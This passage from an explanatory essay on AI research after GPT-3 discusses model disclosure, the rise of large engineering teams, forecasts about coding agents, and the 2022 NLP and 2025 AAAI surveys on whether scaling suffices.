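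Companies that release their models' parameters still publish much more than those that don't. Reflection AI's 2026 report on its Beam model, for example, gives the number of parameters to the nearest hundred million. University research on large models now depends heavily on such releases.

The leading closed laboratories disclosed a little more at the end of 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their recent models. They still kept secret how they had built those models, which OpenAI had described publicly for its best model in 2020.

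### Engineering, large teams and ideas

According to Togelius and Yannakakis, one or two people with ordinary workstations often wrote groundbreaking papers in the early 2010s. GPT-3 needed several teams of specialists, and universities are badly organised for this kind of work. Doctoral students have a few years to produce several first-author papers, but a large project may occupy everyone for years and yield one paper with one first author. Such projects also depend on software engineering that universities don't count as AI research.

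People disagreed about how much respect scaling work deserved. Some of those interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* considered it easy, low-status work that exploits a known idea. One said that once you have the GPU, it's "super simple". Others respected it more because it had produced abilities nobody expected and because outsiders were "underestimating the amount of work that goes into training a large model". The second group better understood where companies were heading. In October 2026, Lambert described it as well known that the field judges its best researchers by how well they implement and scale their ideas on complex computer systems. GPT-3 was an early and very visible example of work that needed these skills, though OpenAI's Dota project had needed them earlier.

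Lambert argues that coding agents may now be shifting value back to ideas. He expects them to become better than any person at programming large groups of GPUs within a few years. He points out that AI was much more about research than engineering before deep learning took off, so the shift would be a partial return to that pattern.

For now this is mostly a forecast by people in the industry. Agents can make up for a small group's shortage of engineers but not for its shortage of GPUs. If agents also learn to choose architectures and data, as Lambert expects for pretraining, human ideas will also lose some of their value. A good early sign of a real shift would be small teams producing methods that large laboratories adopt, as eight people at Google did with the Transformer.

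### What researchers believe

The results changed companies' spending more than researchers' opinions. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP) for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and a few months before ChatGPT. They asked respondents whether they agreed with a statement and then what share of their colleagues would agree. They counted only the 327 respondents who had published at least two papers in the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years, about 5 percent of everyone who qualified.

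The statement about scaling was a strong one: with computing power and data that could exist this century, larger versions of established techniques would be "sufficient to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP".

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling existing techniques will be enough | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
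| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| The field should use more ideas from related sciences | 82% | 53% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |

The gap between 17 and 47 percent was the largest in the survey. Most respondents did not believe in scale, but they overestimated how many of their colleagues did. Michael and colleagues warned that such mistakes can lead young scientists to drop topics they think their colleagues consider pointless. About half of the respondents also thought that some important problems would require explicit grammatical structure or other built-in expert knowledge. When asked where the most influential advances of the next decade would come from, respondents most often chose better ways of formulating problems, though they had expected hardware and data to be the most popular answer.

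The sample was lopsided. Seventy-three percent of respondents worked in universities, and 58 percent were in the United States, compared with 35 percent of the members of the field's main professional association. More than a third had heard about the survey on Twitter. The survey also asked about a strong claim, and someone who doubted that scaling would solve every important problem could still think it was the best use of the next grant. Nobody had asked the same question before GPT-3, so there is no way to tell whether the 17 percent was a rise or a fall.

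Three years later, a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked about a different goal, artificial general intelligence. Van der Weij reported in a forum post that 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve it. This result can't show a trend, because the AAAI survey had no earlier round to compare with and the 2022 survey had asked about language problems. TechSpot nevertheless presented it as growing doubt about scaling.

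The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67 percent worked mainly in universities and 19 percent in companies. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over half chose reasoning and 31 percent chose robots and other AI with a body, so the 76 percent probably represents fewer than 475 people. Of those who chose reasoning, 62 percent thought that a system with human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic, meaning that it followed explicit rules. The leading models have since become much better at mathematics and are still mostly neural networks, though a symbolic program checked some of their best proofs.

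Both surveys asked whether scaling would be enough to reach a distant goal. They did not ask about the decision a laboratory director has to make, which is whether a larger run is a better use of next year's money than the alternatives.
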